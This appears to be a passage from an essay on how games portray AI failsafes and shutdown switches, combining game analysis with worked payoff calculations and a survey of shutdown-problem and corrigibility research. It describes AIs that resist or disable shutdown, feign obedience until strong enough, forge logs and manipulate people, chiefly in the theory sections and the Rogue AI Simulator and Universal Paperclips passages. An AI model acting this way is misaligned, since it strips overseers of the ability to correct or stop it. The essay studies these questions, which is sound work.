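The switch already exists when the job begins, so the player decides only when to use it, not whether to install it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company loses 10 points from a shutdown and 200 from a disaster. If the player has to act now or never, shutting down is the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeds 5 per cent. A player who initially puts the chance at 2 per cent should leave the AI running. Then the player finds a forged log entry, which an AI heading for disaster is four times as likely to produce as a harmless one. The chance rises to about 7.5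 per cent, and the player should shut the AI down.

At that point the AI is still more than 90 per cent likely to be harmless. A sensible player will therefore shut down many systems that would have done no damage, and will have to defend this to people who saw nothing go wrong. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the false alarms, but an AI that has learned to deceive can make its logs look clean, so a week without problems is weaker evidence of safety than it would be with an honest AI.

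Watson describes no downside to pulling the switch and doesn't promise that it works, but does explain that decisions carry over from one career to the next and accumulate in a lasting world. A bad shutdown decision can therefore affect the player's later jobs, whereas in *Artificial Superintelligence* the next universe erases most of the effects of such a decision.

### The layered failsafes of *Horizon Zero Dawn*

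*Horizon Zero Dawn*, Guerrilla Games' 2017 action game, has several failsafes in its plot, but the player makes no decisions about them. The player controls Aloy, a thirty-first-century huntress who learns from old recordings how an earlier civilisation destroyed itself. The people who made those decisions have been dead for a thousand years.

One of those people was Ted Faro, whose company sold war robots that could copy themselves and run on living matter. According to Horizon Wiki, Faro insisted on leaving no backdoor in their code, and their encryption was stronger than any military required. This was a defensible choice for a weapon, because an enemy who found the off switch would win the battle. Then a glitch cut one swarm off from its chain of command. According to Villains Wiki, Faro told his programmers to regain control by uploading an update, and they had to remind him that he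 had told them to leave no backdoor.

Experts in the story estimated that cracking the robots' shutdown codes would take half a century, but the robots would destroy all life in sixteen months at most. This substitute for the missing failsafe would have come decades too late. The scientist Elisabet Sobeck accepted this and designed an AI, GAIA, to bring life back afterwards. One of GAIA's functions spent decades cracking the codes and eventually shut the robots down. Anyone who controls that function can also switch the robots back on, which gives some support to Faro's original fear of a backdoor.

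Faro had changed his mind about off switches by the time Sobeck was designing GAIA, and he pressed for one. According to Horizon Wiki's *Master Override*, Sobeck resisted until GAIA sided with Faro. Game Rant says GAIA requested the device. Theorists who model off switches try to work out what would make a machine accept one, while *Horizon*'s writers simply made GAIA willing to. The Master Override could purge GAIA or any of its functions, but someone had to carry it to the machine, and the only people who knew about it died.

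HADES, another of GAIA's functions, was also a failsafe. If an attempt to restore life went wrong, HADES would take over, wipe out the results and let GAIA start again. According to Horizon Wiki, this worked all three times it was needed, in 2154, 2161 and 2168. HADES needed the power to take control from GAIA and exterminate all life, which made it the greatest danger in the system when a signal of unknown origin turned GAIA's functions into independent AIs.

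GAIA responded by overloading its own reactor, but HADES survived. Horizon Wiki calls the overload a fail-safe too. It was the most damaging of them all, because it destroyed GAIA and would eventually cause the whole system for restoring the planet to break down.

About twenty years later, Aloy fits the Master Override to a spear and drives it into HADES. In the plot summary PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, this "seemingly" destroys the AI. But her ally Sylens has secretly rigged the spear to transmit HADES to him, and he traps it in a lantern-like cage. SF Encyclopedia infers that he wants to interrogate it. Sylens has turned the player's shutdown into confinement without asking the player.

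Aloy does not purge HADES for good until the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West*. There she also uses the Master Override to return three other functions to their original code, so that a restored GAIA can absorb them again. This kind of failsafe is milder than a purge, and more useful when people depend on the machine, because it corrects the fault without destroying the system.

### The endings of *Deus Ex*, *Mass Effect 3* and *SOMA*

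*Deus Ex* (2000) leaves the decision to the player in its last level. The player's character, the agent JC Denton, can merge with Helios, an AI that wants to govern the world through him. He can instead kill the magnate Bob Page and return power to the Illuminati, a secret society. Or he can destroy the hub that carries the world's communications, so that neither Helios nor anyone else can use the network to rule.

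Destroying the hub comes closest to pressing an off switch, and it works. The player knows the main drawback in advance, because the people who favour each plan argue for it over the radio. Without the network, civilisation falls into a new dark age. Nobody built the hub to be blown up in an emergency, and Denton destroys something everyone depends on because nobody prepared a smaller remedy. The game ends as soon as he has chosen, so the player can reverse the decision only by loading a saved game.

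In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), machines called the Reapers wipe out advanced civilisations every 50,000 years. The civilisations they destroyed handed down blueprints for a device called the Crucible, each hoping that a later one could use it. The player's character, Commander Shepard, reaches the controls at the end of the game and has up to three options.

Shepard can destroy the Reapers, which also kills every other artificial being, including one of Shepard's crew and an allied people, the geth. Shepard can take control of the Reapers by dying and becoming the mind that directs them. Or Shepard can merge all living things with machines without their consent. Chris Hepler, one of the writers, said in a 2021 interview that the team deliberately gave each option a moral fault. Destruction is flawed because it causes those deaths and does nothing about the conflict between people and their machines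 that the Reapers claim to be preventing.

Shepard learns all this from the Catalyst, the intelligence behind the Reapers, so the player has to rely on a hostile AI's own account of the controls when deciding whether to stop it. Some fans concluded that the Reapers had caused Shepard to hallucinate the scene and that only choosing to destroy them would break their hold. Hepler denied that the writers had meant this, but a suspicious player had good reason to consider it.

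The account turns out to be true, and all three options work, but none can be reversed within the story. In the original ending, every option destroyed the network that ships use to travel between stars. After players protested, BioWare, the developer, released an extended version in June 2012 in which the network is not completely destroyed. The new version also lets Shepard reject every option, and so decline to use the failsafe, in which case the Reapers win.

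*SOMA* (2015) gives the player much less guidance. It takes place in an underwater research station after a disaster has killed everyone on the surface. The station's AI, the WAU, preserves the remaining people in whatever form it can, and some of them are in a dreadful state. Late in the game, the player can destroy the WAU or leave it alone.

Johan Ross, an employee of the station, urges the player to destroy the WAU. The player has seen what the WAU does to people but can't know whether it would improve with time, and destroying it may end the last life on the station. The final events are the same either way, and the game doesn't show the long-term result of either choice, so the player never learns whether the decision was right. As in the other two games, the player can undo the choice only by loading a saved game.

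### What a failsafe costs and how the game keeps score

A fan known as Audemus published a modification of *Mass Effect 3* that removes the drawbacks of destroying the Reapers. The other artificial beings survive, and so can Shepard. The modification also removes the other two options, but few players would have a reason to choose them once the failsafe has no drawbacks and always works.

The same thing happens in a game where the player and one rival race to build AI, and whoever finishes first decides how the game ends. Suppose that without a failsafe, the player finishes first with probability 0.70, and each side's AI has a 0.20 probability of ending in disaster. The player's chance of a safe win is then 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.

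If a failsafe has no downside and never fails, a player who installs it still finishes first with probability 0.70, and every one of those wins is safe. The chance of a safe win rises by 0.14, and the chance of disaster falls by the same amount. A selfish player, a cautious player and a player who thinks the danger is much exaggerated will all install it.

The player faces a real decision only when the failsafe has a drawback. Suppose that testing and fitting it slows the player down, so that the chance of finishing first falls from 0.70 to 0.55. Suppose also that it is imperfect, reducing the player's own risk of disaster from 0.20 to 0.05. The rival has no failsafe, so its risk stays at 0.20. The probability of a safe win is now 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52. The probability of disaster is 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.20, or about 0.12.

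| Result | No failsafe | Free and perfect failsafe | Costly and imperfect failsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player wins safely | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| The rival wins safely | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Disaster | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Over a hundred games, installing the failsafe loses the player about four wins and prevents about eight disasters. Most people would say the world is better off with it. But if the game awards one point for a safe win and nothing for any other result, the player's best strategy is to leave the failsafe out, because coming second in a world that survives scores the same as destroying the world.

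Reducing the player's own risk further wouldn't make the failsafe worth installing. Even if the failsafe removed that risk completely, the probability of a safe win would be 0.55, still below the 0.56 without it. The designer would have to make the failsafe faster. If the player's own risk stays at 0.05, installing the failsafe makes a safe win more likely only when the chance of finishing first is above about 0.59. A player who cares only about winning will therefore give up 11 percentage points of that chance for the failsafe, but not 15.

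Changing the score is easier. If a safe win is still worth one point and a safe defeat nothing, a disaster has to cost the player a little under half a point before the failsafe pays:

0.52 − 0.12 × penalty > 0.56 − 0.20 × penalty

With the unrounded figures, this holds for any penalty above about 0.45. The designer could instead leave the score for disaster at zero and reward the player for losing safely. The player then does better with the failsafe if second place in a surviving world is worth more than about 0.31 of a win. Both changes are small, and a designer who wanted players to ignore the failsafe could reverse them just as easily.

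This makes a player's choice hard to interpret. In a game that rewards only winning, a player who leaves out the failsafe may think AI is very dangerous and have correctly calculated that leaving it out is the better move. The same player might install it if the designer changed the penalty.

Unlimited retries also make the failsafe less useful. A player who restarts after every defeat or disaster and stops at the first safe win needs about 1.8 attempts on average without the failsafe and 1.9 with it, so installing it only delays that win. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, where progress survives a restart, the player would have even less reason to install one.

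Even if the player installs the failsafe, a good deal of danger remains. The rival's AI accounts for 0.09 of the remaining 0.12, and the player's failsafe has no effect on that AI.

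## Whether a shutdown switch would work, in theory and in the games

The calculations so far have given each failsafe a fixed chance of working. That is reasonable for a fire extinguisher, which a fire doesn't interfere with, but a capable AI might interfere with its shutdown switch. The chance that the switch works would then depend partly on the AI.

### Why a machine might prevent its own shutdown

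The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the danger with a machine whose only job is to fetch coffee. As Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the machine needs no fear of death to resist shutdown. It can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes part of the job. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI chooses whatever it expects to achieve its goal best.
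2. For most goals, it will achieve more if it keeps running.
3. It knows that people can shut it down, and it is able to interfere.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the advantage of continuing, even when people ask it to stop.

If all four are true, the AI will try to prevent its shutdown. Critics have attacked each of them.

Real systems may not choose in the way the argument assumes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising anything. The argument can still hold without strict maximising, though. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves his results for a wider class of agents, and it is enough for him that a machine acts as if it wanted something.

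The claim about most goals is hard to check, because nobody can list the possible goals or say how likely each one is. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the claim also requires a definition of what it takes to promote a goal. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took a mathematical approach, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assumed that a machine is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. In a situation that the training never covered, every set of rewards that favours shutdown then has a counterpart that favours staying on. The more ways there are of staying on, the smaller the share of these sets that favours shutdown.

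Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one before, and modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contains a related objection to earlier theorems, which is that we can infer little about what an agent will actually do from what it would do under most rearrangements of its values.

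Whether an AI can interfere with its own shutdown depends on what it can understand and control. Thornley's harmless example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no concept of people shutting it down and no way to stop them. A more capable AI might copy itself to other servers, make threats or block access to its power supply. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, recommends permissions and barriers outside the AI, which don't depend on its cooperation. These work only while the AI can't get round them, for example by persuading an employee to help it.

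Thorstad's main objection concerns the last premise. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when Thorstad asks. An AI might likewise prefer running to stopping, yet prefer stopping once someone has asked. The AI could also learn from the request, since people who urgently want it to stop probably know of some danger. A catastrophe would thwart many of the goals an AI might have. Thorstad accepts that an AI won't always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

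*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which an AI that cares about people would still resist being switched off. An AI with the goal of making people feel satisfied might conclude that drugs do this best. It would be eager to learn which drugs work, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because that would stop it from drugging people. So Thorstad's reply works only if the AI cares about people's wishes in roughly the right way.

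According to Thorstad, some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but clearer instructions greatly reduce this, and the evidence is too limited to show how a far more capable AI would behave.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical form to the idea that a request carries information. The game is a game-theory model, a set of choices and payoffs that can be analyzed without anyone playing it. A machine tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options: act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

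Suppose the machine believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the person knows which it is and decides accordingly, the options are worth:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine should wait for the person's decision, because the person will allow a good action and block a bad one. It has no reason to disable the switch, since a press would show that the action was bad by the machine's own standard. A machine that treated the press as a random event would learn nothing from it and would not have this reason to wait.

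People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one:

wait: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This is above zero only while *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At 50 per cent, the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth −1. In this example, an unreliable person does little damage, because the machine's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off.

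If the machine instead thinks the action is probably good, its best alternative to asking is to go ahead. A machine that is certain of the +10 gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by waiting. It gains nothing by asking a perfect judge, and asking a judge who might be wrong lowers its expected payoff. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the machine's confidence.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Best alternative to waiting | Waiting pays if the person errs less than |
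|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | −2 | 6 | Switch off | 43 per cent of the time |
| 90 per cent | 7 | 9 | Act at once | 18 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.7 | 9.9 | Act at once | 2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | Act at once | Never |

A machine has the least reason to leave its shutdown switch working when it is confidently wrong, which is when people would need the switch most.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always wait for a person's decision. They write that if a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the game in which the person first signals their preferences to the machine. As in the original game, a machine facing a fully rational person never disables the switch. If the person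 is fallible, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and it may disable the switch even then.

### Bad answers, private knowledge and faulty code

Neth shows that an AI can do better by not consulting its owner even if her answers are rarely misleading. In his example, an assistant program is 90 per cent sure that its owner, Alice, will like an expensive hotel. It puts the value of the booking anywhere between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking her first raises this to 40.5, because she will turn down a hotel she would dislike. But her answer might be misleading because she misheard the question, lied or didn't know what she wanted. If this happens more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the program does better to book without asking.

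One defence is that the program is right to overrule an unreliable owner. Neth replies that whether it is right depends on its starting beliefs. A program with strange beliefs could be equally confident about a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. The model was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but now they have to get the starting beliefs right instead. Neth also doubts that every rational machine would seek the information. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and may refuse even free information, because it could be misleading.

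A machine that can get the same information from another source may prefer to disable the switch, find out what it needs and only then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated this condition themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws attention to it.

Even a person who never errs can be a poor judge if the machine has information they lack. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), someone wants to delete files on a computer that has either an old or a new operating system, and only they know which. The machine has code that works on just one of the systems, and only the machine can observe which one. Matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system scores −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5.

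Suppose that all four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and that the machine can ask for permission but can't tell the person which code it has. If it always asks, an owner of the old system should refuse and an owner of the new one should accept, which gives the person an average payoff of 1. The machine does better if it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which bypasses the person half the time. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is new, and their average payoff rises to 1.75.

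*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes how a programming mistake could make a machine ignore an order to shut down. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns a person's goals from what the person does. The off-switch game is based on this approach. Carey supposes a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a mistake with a plus sign, which in some situations makes the machine count a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A safe alternative is worth 1, but the faulty machine expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action even when the person orders it to shut down. This happens in 5 per cent of all cases and adds an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the 2 that the person could gain at best.

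A hard-wired switch that overrides the machine's reasoning solves the problem and gives the person an average of 0.9. But if the machine can find a way around the switch, the losses return. Carey concludes that a shutdown system should depend on as little as possible, perhaps on one small module that engineers have verified. People need the switch when their other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't require the rest of the code to be correct.

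### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an AI lets people alter it or turn it off and doesn't deceive them. It also repairs broken safety devices, or at least reports them, and any new AI it builds is corrigible too.

Correction often means changing the AI's goals, which Bostrom thought an AI would protect even more firmly than its existence. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes this on the grounds that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If that is right, rationality alone wouldn't make an AI resist the change, although its training still might.

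The shutdown problem is a small test case for corrigibility. Soares and colleagues look for a set of rewards under which an AI shuts down when someone presses a button but has no reason to prevent or cause the press. Any AI it builds must also obey the button, and the first AI should otherwise do its normal work.

Rewarding the AI for shutting down makes it indifferent to the shutdown button only if the reward exactly equals the value of carrying on. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the AI, and its programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 4, the AI gets 7 on average and would give up anything less than 3 to keep the button unpressed. If shutdown is worth 16, it gets 13 on average and would give up just as much to make sure the button is pressed. It might even do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

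Carey shows that indifference is fragile. In one of his examples, the machine goes to the button and allows people to shut it down if avoiding the button would lower its reward by 0.01, but avoids the button if doing so would raise its reward by 0.01. An AI could easily gain that much by finding another use for the button's parts.

Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for tampering, because the AI would still have a reason to look for tampering that the penalty doesn't cover. *The Law of Stop* cites a more drastic proposal from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), in which avoiding shutdown would count as infinitely worse than failing at any task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that no single reward function can meet all five shutdown requirements across the range of settings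 it covers.

Thornley's three theorems show that the difficulty extends beyond rewards. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent a press, according to its preference. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. Developers want an AI that works on long projects to be patient, so they would have to trade some usefulness for control.

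Thornley has proposed an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between a longer and a shorter run. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026 to collect coins in a simple grid world. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The agent picks a length at random and collects as many coins as it can in that time. Thorstad objects that it would still pick at random if the longer run offered vastly more coins. He calls such a loss of performance a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting before anyone has shown how serious the problem is. Some loss seems unavoidable, though, because an agent that lengthens its run whenever that earns it more coins also has a reason to block a shutdown.

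Conitzer explores the stranger solution of making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI sits in a weak enclosure inside a strong one, with the off button between the two. An AI too weak to break out of the inner enclosure does its ordinary work, while one strong enough to be dangerous breaks out, presses the button and stops. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend a similar design and argue that the risk of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious.

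Conitzer is wary of his own proposal. The AI might do enormous damage to make sure it stays off. Its owners might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and restarting the AI, which would defeat the purpose. Even an AI that readily obeys people is safe only if those people judge it correctly and are willing to give up what it earns them.

### Three questions to ask about a game's switch

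The theory suggests a simple test of realism for any game with a failsafe:

- Can the switch fail?
- Does the AI behave differently because the switch exists?
- Can the player be wrong about the AI?

The AI Launch Game, the dice game about rival laboratories, passes on all three counts, although its failsafe is an audit. With eight players and one runaway program, a group that picks a laboratory at random finds the program one time in eight. When the program is at risk of discovery, it gets its own laboratory to help hide it, so the other players can easily suspect the wrong laboratory.

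*Rogue AI Simulator* also passes, but with the roles reversed, because the player is the AI. Surefire Games' *Become an All-Powerful Robot in Rogue AI Simulator* explains that the player can pretend to obey to win the humans' trust, though some humans are clever enough to notice. According to Kowatek's *Rogue AI Simulator Review*, a player who is too aggressive gets shut down early, so the player gathers resources while hiding their purpose. Because the player behaves well to avoid being shut down, the humans can't rely on what they observe. Their power to stop the AI fails if they trust it until it is independent enough to win.

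In many story games, the script determines whether a shutdown switch works. The shutdown options in *Deus Ex* and *Mass Effect 3* always work, and the override in *Horizon Zero Dawn* fails to destroy its target only because the plot requires it. *Mass Effect 3* also leaves out the AI's incentive to resist. Its hostile AI explains the controls truthfully, but an AI with a reason to survive might lie about them or lock the door.

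Nell Watson's *AI Guardians* does better on the third question, because its AI has learned to deceive. In *Feed the AI*, by contrast, the player's choice of upgrades decides whether the AI protects humanity, optimises it or dominates it, according to the game's Deku Deals page. The page also promises the feeling of "control slipping away" as the AI gains power, but if the upgrades do what their labels say, the player can lose control of the AI without ever misjudging it.

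Leaving out the switch doesn't make a game more realistic. In *A Game About AI*, according to its Steam description, water runs dry and wars break out, with no way to prevent either. This shows a player that the designer has ruled out a shutdown, but not how one might fail.

### What a perfect switch teaches

A game could realistically give players a switch that always works in its early turns, when the AI is still weak. MuZero, for example, will stop whenever its owners want it to. But it is a mistake to let the same switch work equally well on a superintelligence, because players then learn that they lose nothing by waiting.

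Suppose an AI earns the player 10 points a turn for up to ten turns, and a disaster costs 200. The player plans to press the switch at the end of some turn, and nothing goes wrong before then. With a perfect switch, the best plan is to press it after turn 10 and keep all 100 points. Now suppose the AI gets better at interfering as it grows, so that the chance of the switch failing is 1 per cent after the first turn, 4 per cent after the second, 9 per cent after the third and so on, up to 100 per cent after the tenth. A failed switch means disaster. The average result of pressing after turn *n* is 10*n* − 2*n*²:

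| Turn after which the player presses | Chance that the switch fails | Average score with a perfect switch | Average score with a failing switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 per cent | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 per cent | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 25 per cent | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 per cent | 100 | −100 |

The numbers are invented, but any failure rate that climbs steeply enough makes it best to press the switch earlier. A player who has learned from perfect switches would wait until turn 10, when the switch no longer works. Pressing it in time means giving up most of the possible income while the AI still seems harmless. Conitzer worries about the temptation to wait, which a game with a perfect switch removes.

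A perfect switch also makes it easier for players to misread an AI's good behaviour. An AI that can't interfere with the switch has less to gain by pretending to be safe, while one that can may behave well for a long time only because it isn't ready to act. Players who have never met an AI that can interfere with the switch may come to assume that any AI that hasn't caused trouble is safe.

### The designers' case for a reliable switch

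Designers still have good reasons to make the switch reliable. Players need to see what their choices do, and someone who has saved for an hour to buy a switch will feel cheated if a hidden die roll makes it fail. A random failure also wouldn't teach the theory, because it would look more like an equipment fault than interference by a machine that had a reason to interfere.

A reliable switch can also focus attention on whether a shutdown is worth its consequences. The ending of *Deus Ex* is about whether stopping Helios is worth a new dark age, and a one-in-four chance that the explosives fail would only distract from that. Making the switch reliable is probably right for a short story with a single shutdown scene.

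In a longer game, the designer can let the switch fail sometimes and still keep its effects clear, provided the player can discover why it failed. The off-switch model could supply the rule for when it fails. Suppose an AI asks permission before each major action and is 90 per cent confident that the action is good. With the payoffs used earlier, it keeps asking as long as the player's answers are wrong less than 18 per cent of the time. If the player has answered two of the last ten requests wrongly, the error rate is 20 per cent, so the AI stops asking.

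If the game displays both numbers, the player can anticipate the failure and try to prevent it by studying each request for longer or funding work that makes the AI less confident. This would still be easier than the real problem, since nobody can read a real machine's confidence off a screen. But a player who lost control of the AI could trace the loss to particular answers, which would be impossible if the failure were random.

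## Games in which the player is the AI

A player who is the AI can lose the game if humans use a shutdown switch, and has to treat every human precaution as an obstacle, whereas a player who runs a laboratory wants the switch to work. Playing as the AI makes it easy to understand why an AI might be reluctant to stop, because people usually don't want to stop either when they have a half-finished factory and a rising score.

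Frank Lantz, who teaches game studies at New York University, built *Universal Paperclips* and released it on 9 October 2017. The player acts as Bostrom's paperclip-making AI. Lantz wanted intelligent people to notice themselves becoming "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". He had started the game partly to learn JavaScript and partly because he liked working in a genre that other designers considered garbage. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, two million people had played it by the time an interviewer asked Lantz to justify his field.

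### Clips, money and trust

At first the screen shows little more than a count of zero and a button that makes one paperclip. Each clip uses an inch of wire, and the player sells clips to buy more wire. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces an early screen in which the player has made 37 clips and sold eight at 25 cents each, leaving $2 in the bank. The next spool of wire costs $16, the price of 64 clips. A player who runs out of both wire and money has to beg the AI's human supervisors for cash, according to an essay in Vice.

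Nothing on this screen shows that the player is a machine. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) compares the opening with *Lemonade Stand*, a 1979 game about a child's business. After a hundred clicks, the player can buy machines that make clips automatically. At 2,000 clips, the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification" appears, and the player gains access to computing power.

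Humans ration that power through trust, which limits the AI's combined number of processors and units of memory, according to Universal Paperclips Wiki. The AI uses "operations" to complete new projects. Processors determine how fast it generates operations, and memory determines how many it can hold at once. It therefore can't complete a project that requires 30,000 operations until people trust it with enough memory. The AI earns trust by passing production milestones and by doing things people value, such as achieving world peace (12 points) or curing male baldness (20 points).

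Processors also generate creativity, which some projects require. The game's code calculates the speed from the number of processors, *p*:

creativity speed = log₁₀(*p*) × *p*^1.1 + *p* − 1

One processor gives a creativity speed of zero, ten give about 22, and a hundred give about 416. Going from ten processors to a hundred therefore produces creativity about nineteen times as fast. Each point of trust that the AI spends on a processor gains it more than the last, so supervisors who hand out trust one point at a time may be less cautious than they think.

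The supervisors can withhold trust, but neither Schmalzer nor Vice describes any way for them to take it back or switch the AI off. They also judge the AI by what it does for them. A cure for cancer benefits them, but it doesn't show them what the AI will do with the processors it gets in return. The player can even spend a point of trust on a project that uses "neuro-resonant frequencies" to influence customers.

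### From HypnoDrones to the last paperclip

The AI can't sell more clips than people want to buy, however efficient it becomes. The player removes this limit by releasing the HypnoDrones, introduced in the game as "Autonomous Aerial Brand Ambassadors". The player then sees messages that all of Earth's resources are available for making clips and that the AI has full autonomy. According to Vice, the player has bribed the humans into accepting the takeover and now turns them into paperclips. The player doesn't see this happen because, as Schmalzer points out, the screen shows only what the AI needs for its goal.

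In the second stage, drones gather matter and turn it into wire for the factories. One screen shows 5.9 octillion grams still available, close to the real mass of the Earth, and drones gathering 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. At that rate they would need about 39,000 years. To speed this up, the player spends clips on more drones and factories, and so learns through play why an AI with a modest goal would want more resources.

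The third stage begins when the AI has used up the Earth and sends out probes that copy themselves. The player has to decide how far to trust them. Probes given more trust work more efficiently, but more of them undergo "value drift" and stop caring about paperclips. On a screen from this stage, the player has launched 2,385 probes, which have produced 77.6 octillion descendants. About one in thirteen of those has drifted. The AI now has the same problem its supervisors had with it. It has no off switch for its probes either, so it fights the ones that have drifted, known as Drifters.

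Once the AI has defeated the Drifters and converted nearly all the matter in the universe, the Drifters' leader offers it exile in a new world. Accepting restarts the game with a small bonus. If the player refuses, the only raw material left is the AI itself, so the player dismantles its equipment piece by piece, ending with its memory, and then makes the last clips by hand with the original button. Schmalzer reports that this takes 120 clicks, while the Vice essayist had 92 inches of wire left. Either way, the total is about 30 septendecillion clips, a three followed by 55 zeros.

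After pushing aside every limit on its work, the AI ends by shutting itself down, because its own parts are the last supply of wire. This fits Bostrom's view that a machine would protect its goal more firmly than its existence. A player who stopped earlier, after the HypnoDrones, could easily think instead that the AI wanted to live.

### Lantz's earlier paper on superintelligent players

Lantz took the paperclips from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. He had already co-written *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016), which considered what games a superintelligence might choose to play with people. Its reasoning was based on the games people play with weaker partners: adults with children, experts with novices, and humans with animals.

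They sorted these games into four kinds. A friendly game, such as peek-a-boo, is one both sides enjoy. In a learning game, the stronger side teaches the weaker, as when someone trains a dog to shake hands. In an observational game, one side only watches, as in birdwatching. A domination game is one the weaker side doesn't enjoy and may be unable to leave. Hunting is the clearest example. They thought domination games would be a severe danger if a superintelligence were the hunter.

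One of the paper's examples is nearly the plot of Lantz's *Universal Paperclips*, with victories instead of paperclips. An AI originally programmed to win as many games as possible might force every living person to play against it all the time. Its aim would be to keep winning, not to punish anyone, and endless games against weak opponents might be the surest way to do that. The paper doesn't mention paperclips, however, and the resemblance doesn't prove that one inspired the other.

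The 2016 paper assumes there will be several superintelligences, because this is closer to people's own experience of games, whereas *Universal Paperclips* has only one until its probes rebel.

### Is a single all-powerful AI too remote?

The essay in Rhizome objected to this part of the game. It called such an AI a "singleton", Bostrom's word for one power that controls the world without rivals. The writer thought the idea remote in 2017 because they expected political breakdown in rich countries to end the hype and surplus money that advanced AI would need. The essay allowed one exception: a technology billionaire might persuade a president to nationalise Silicon Valley and put the billionaire in charge.

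By 2026, the economic part of this looked wrong, because political conflict hadn't stopped companies from spending enormous sums on AI, and their systems could do far more than those of 2017. The doubt about a single AI has held up better. Several companies in the United States and China build leading systems, and no president has merged the American companies under one owner. The game's later stages, where one machine directs everything, are still far from present politics.

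The first stage is much closer. People have to decide how much computing power and freedom of action to give an AI that earns money and does useful research. They face that decision whether there is one such AI or twenty. Rival AIs might limit what any one AI could do about a shutdown, but they wouldn't remove its reason to avoid one.

The Rhizome essay also raised doubts about whether an AI capable of all this would still misread what its makers wanted. The AI in the game doesn't seem to misread them. It understands people well enough to cure their diseases and settle their wars. Its fault is that it doesn't share their aims and does these things to obtain more processors.

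The other doubt is whether such an AI would destroy humanity, since it might see people as a valuable resource. Isaksen and colleagues give this some support, arguing that humans would be worth studying as the most advanced general intelligences on the planet apart from the superintelligences themselves. But an AI could study people without leaving them free. The AI in the game also values people as customers, but only until it can make clips without them.

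### Suspicion as a failsafe

In *Universal Paperclips*, humans give the AI trust until they no longer matter. In *Endgame: Singularity* (2005) and *Rogue AI Simulator*, humans can stop the AI from the start of the game, and they do if they become suspicious enough. The player of *Endgame: Singularity* therefore has to expand unnoticed.

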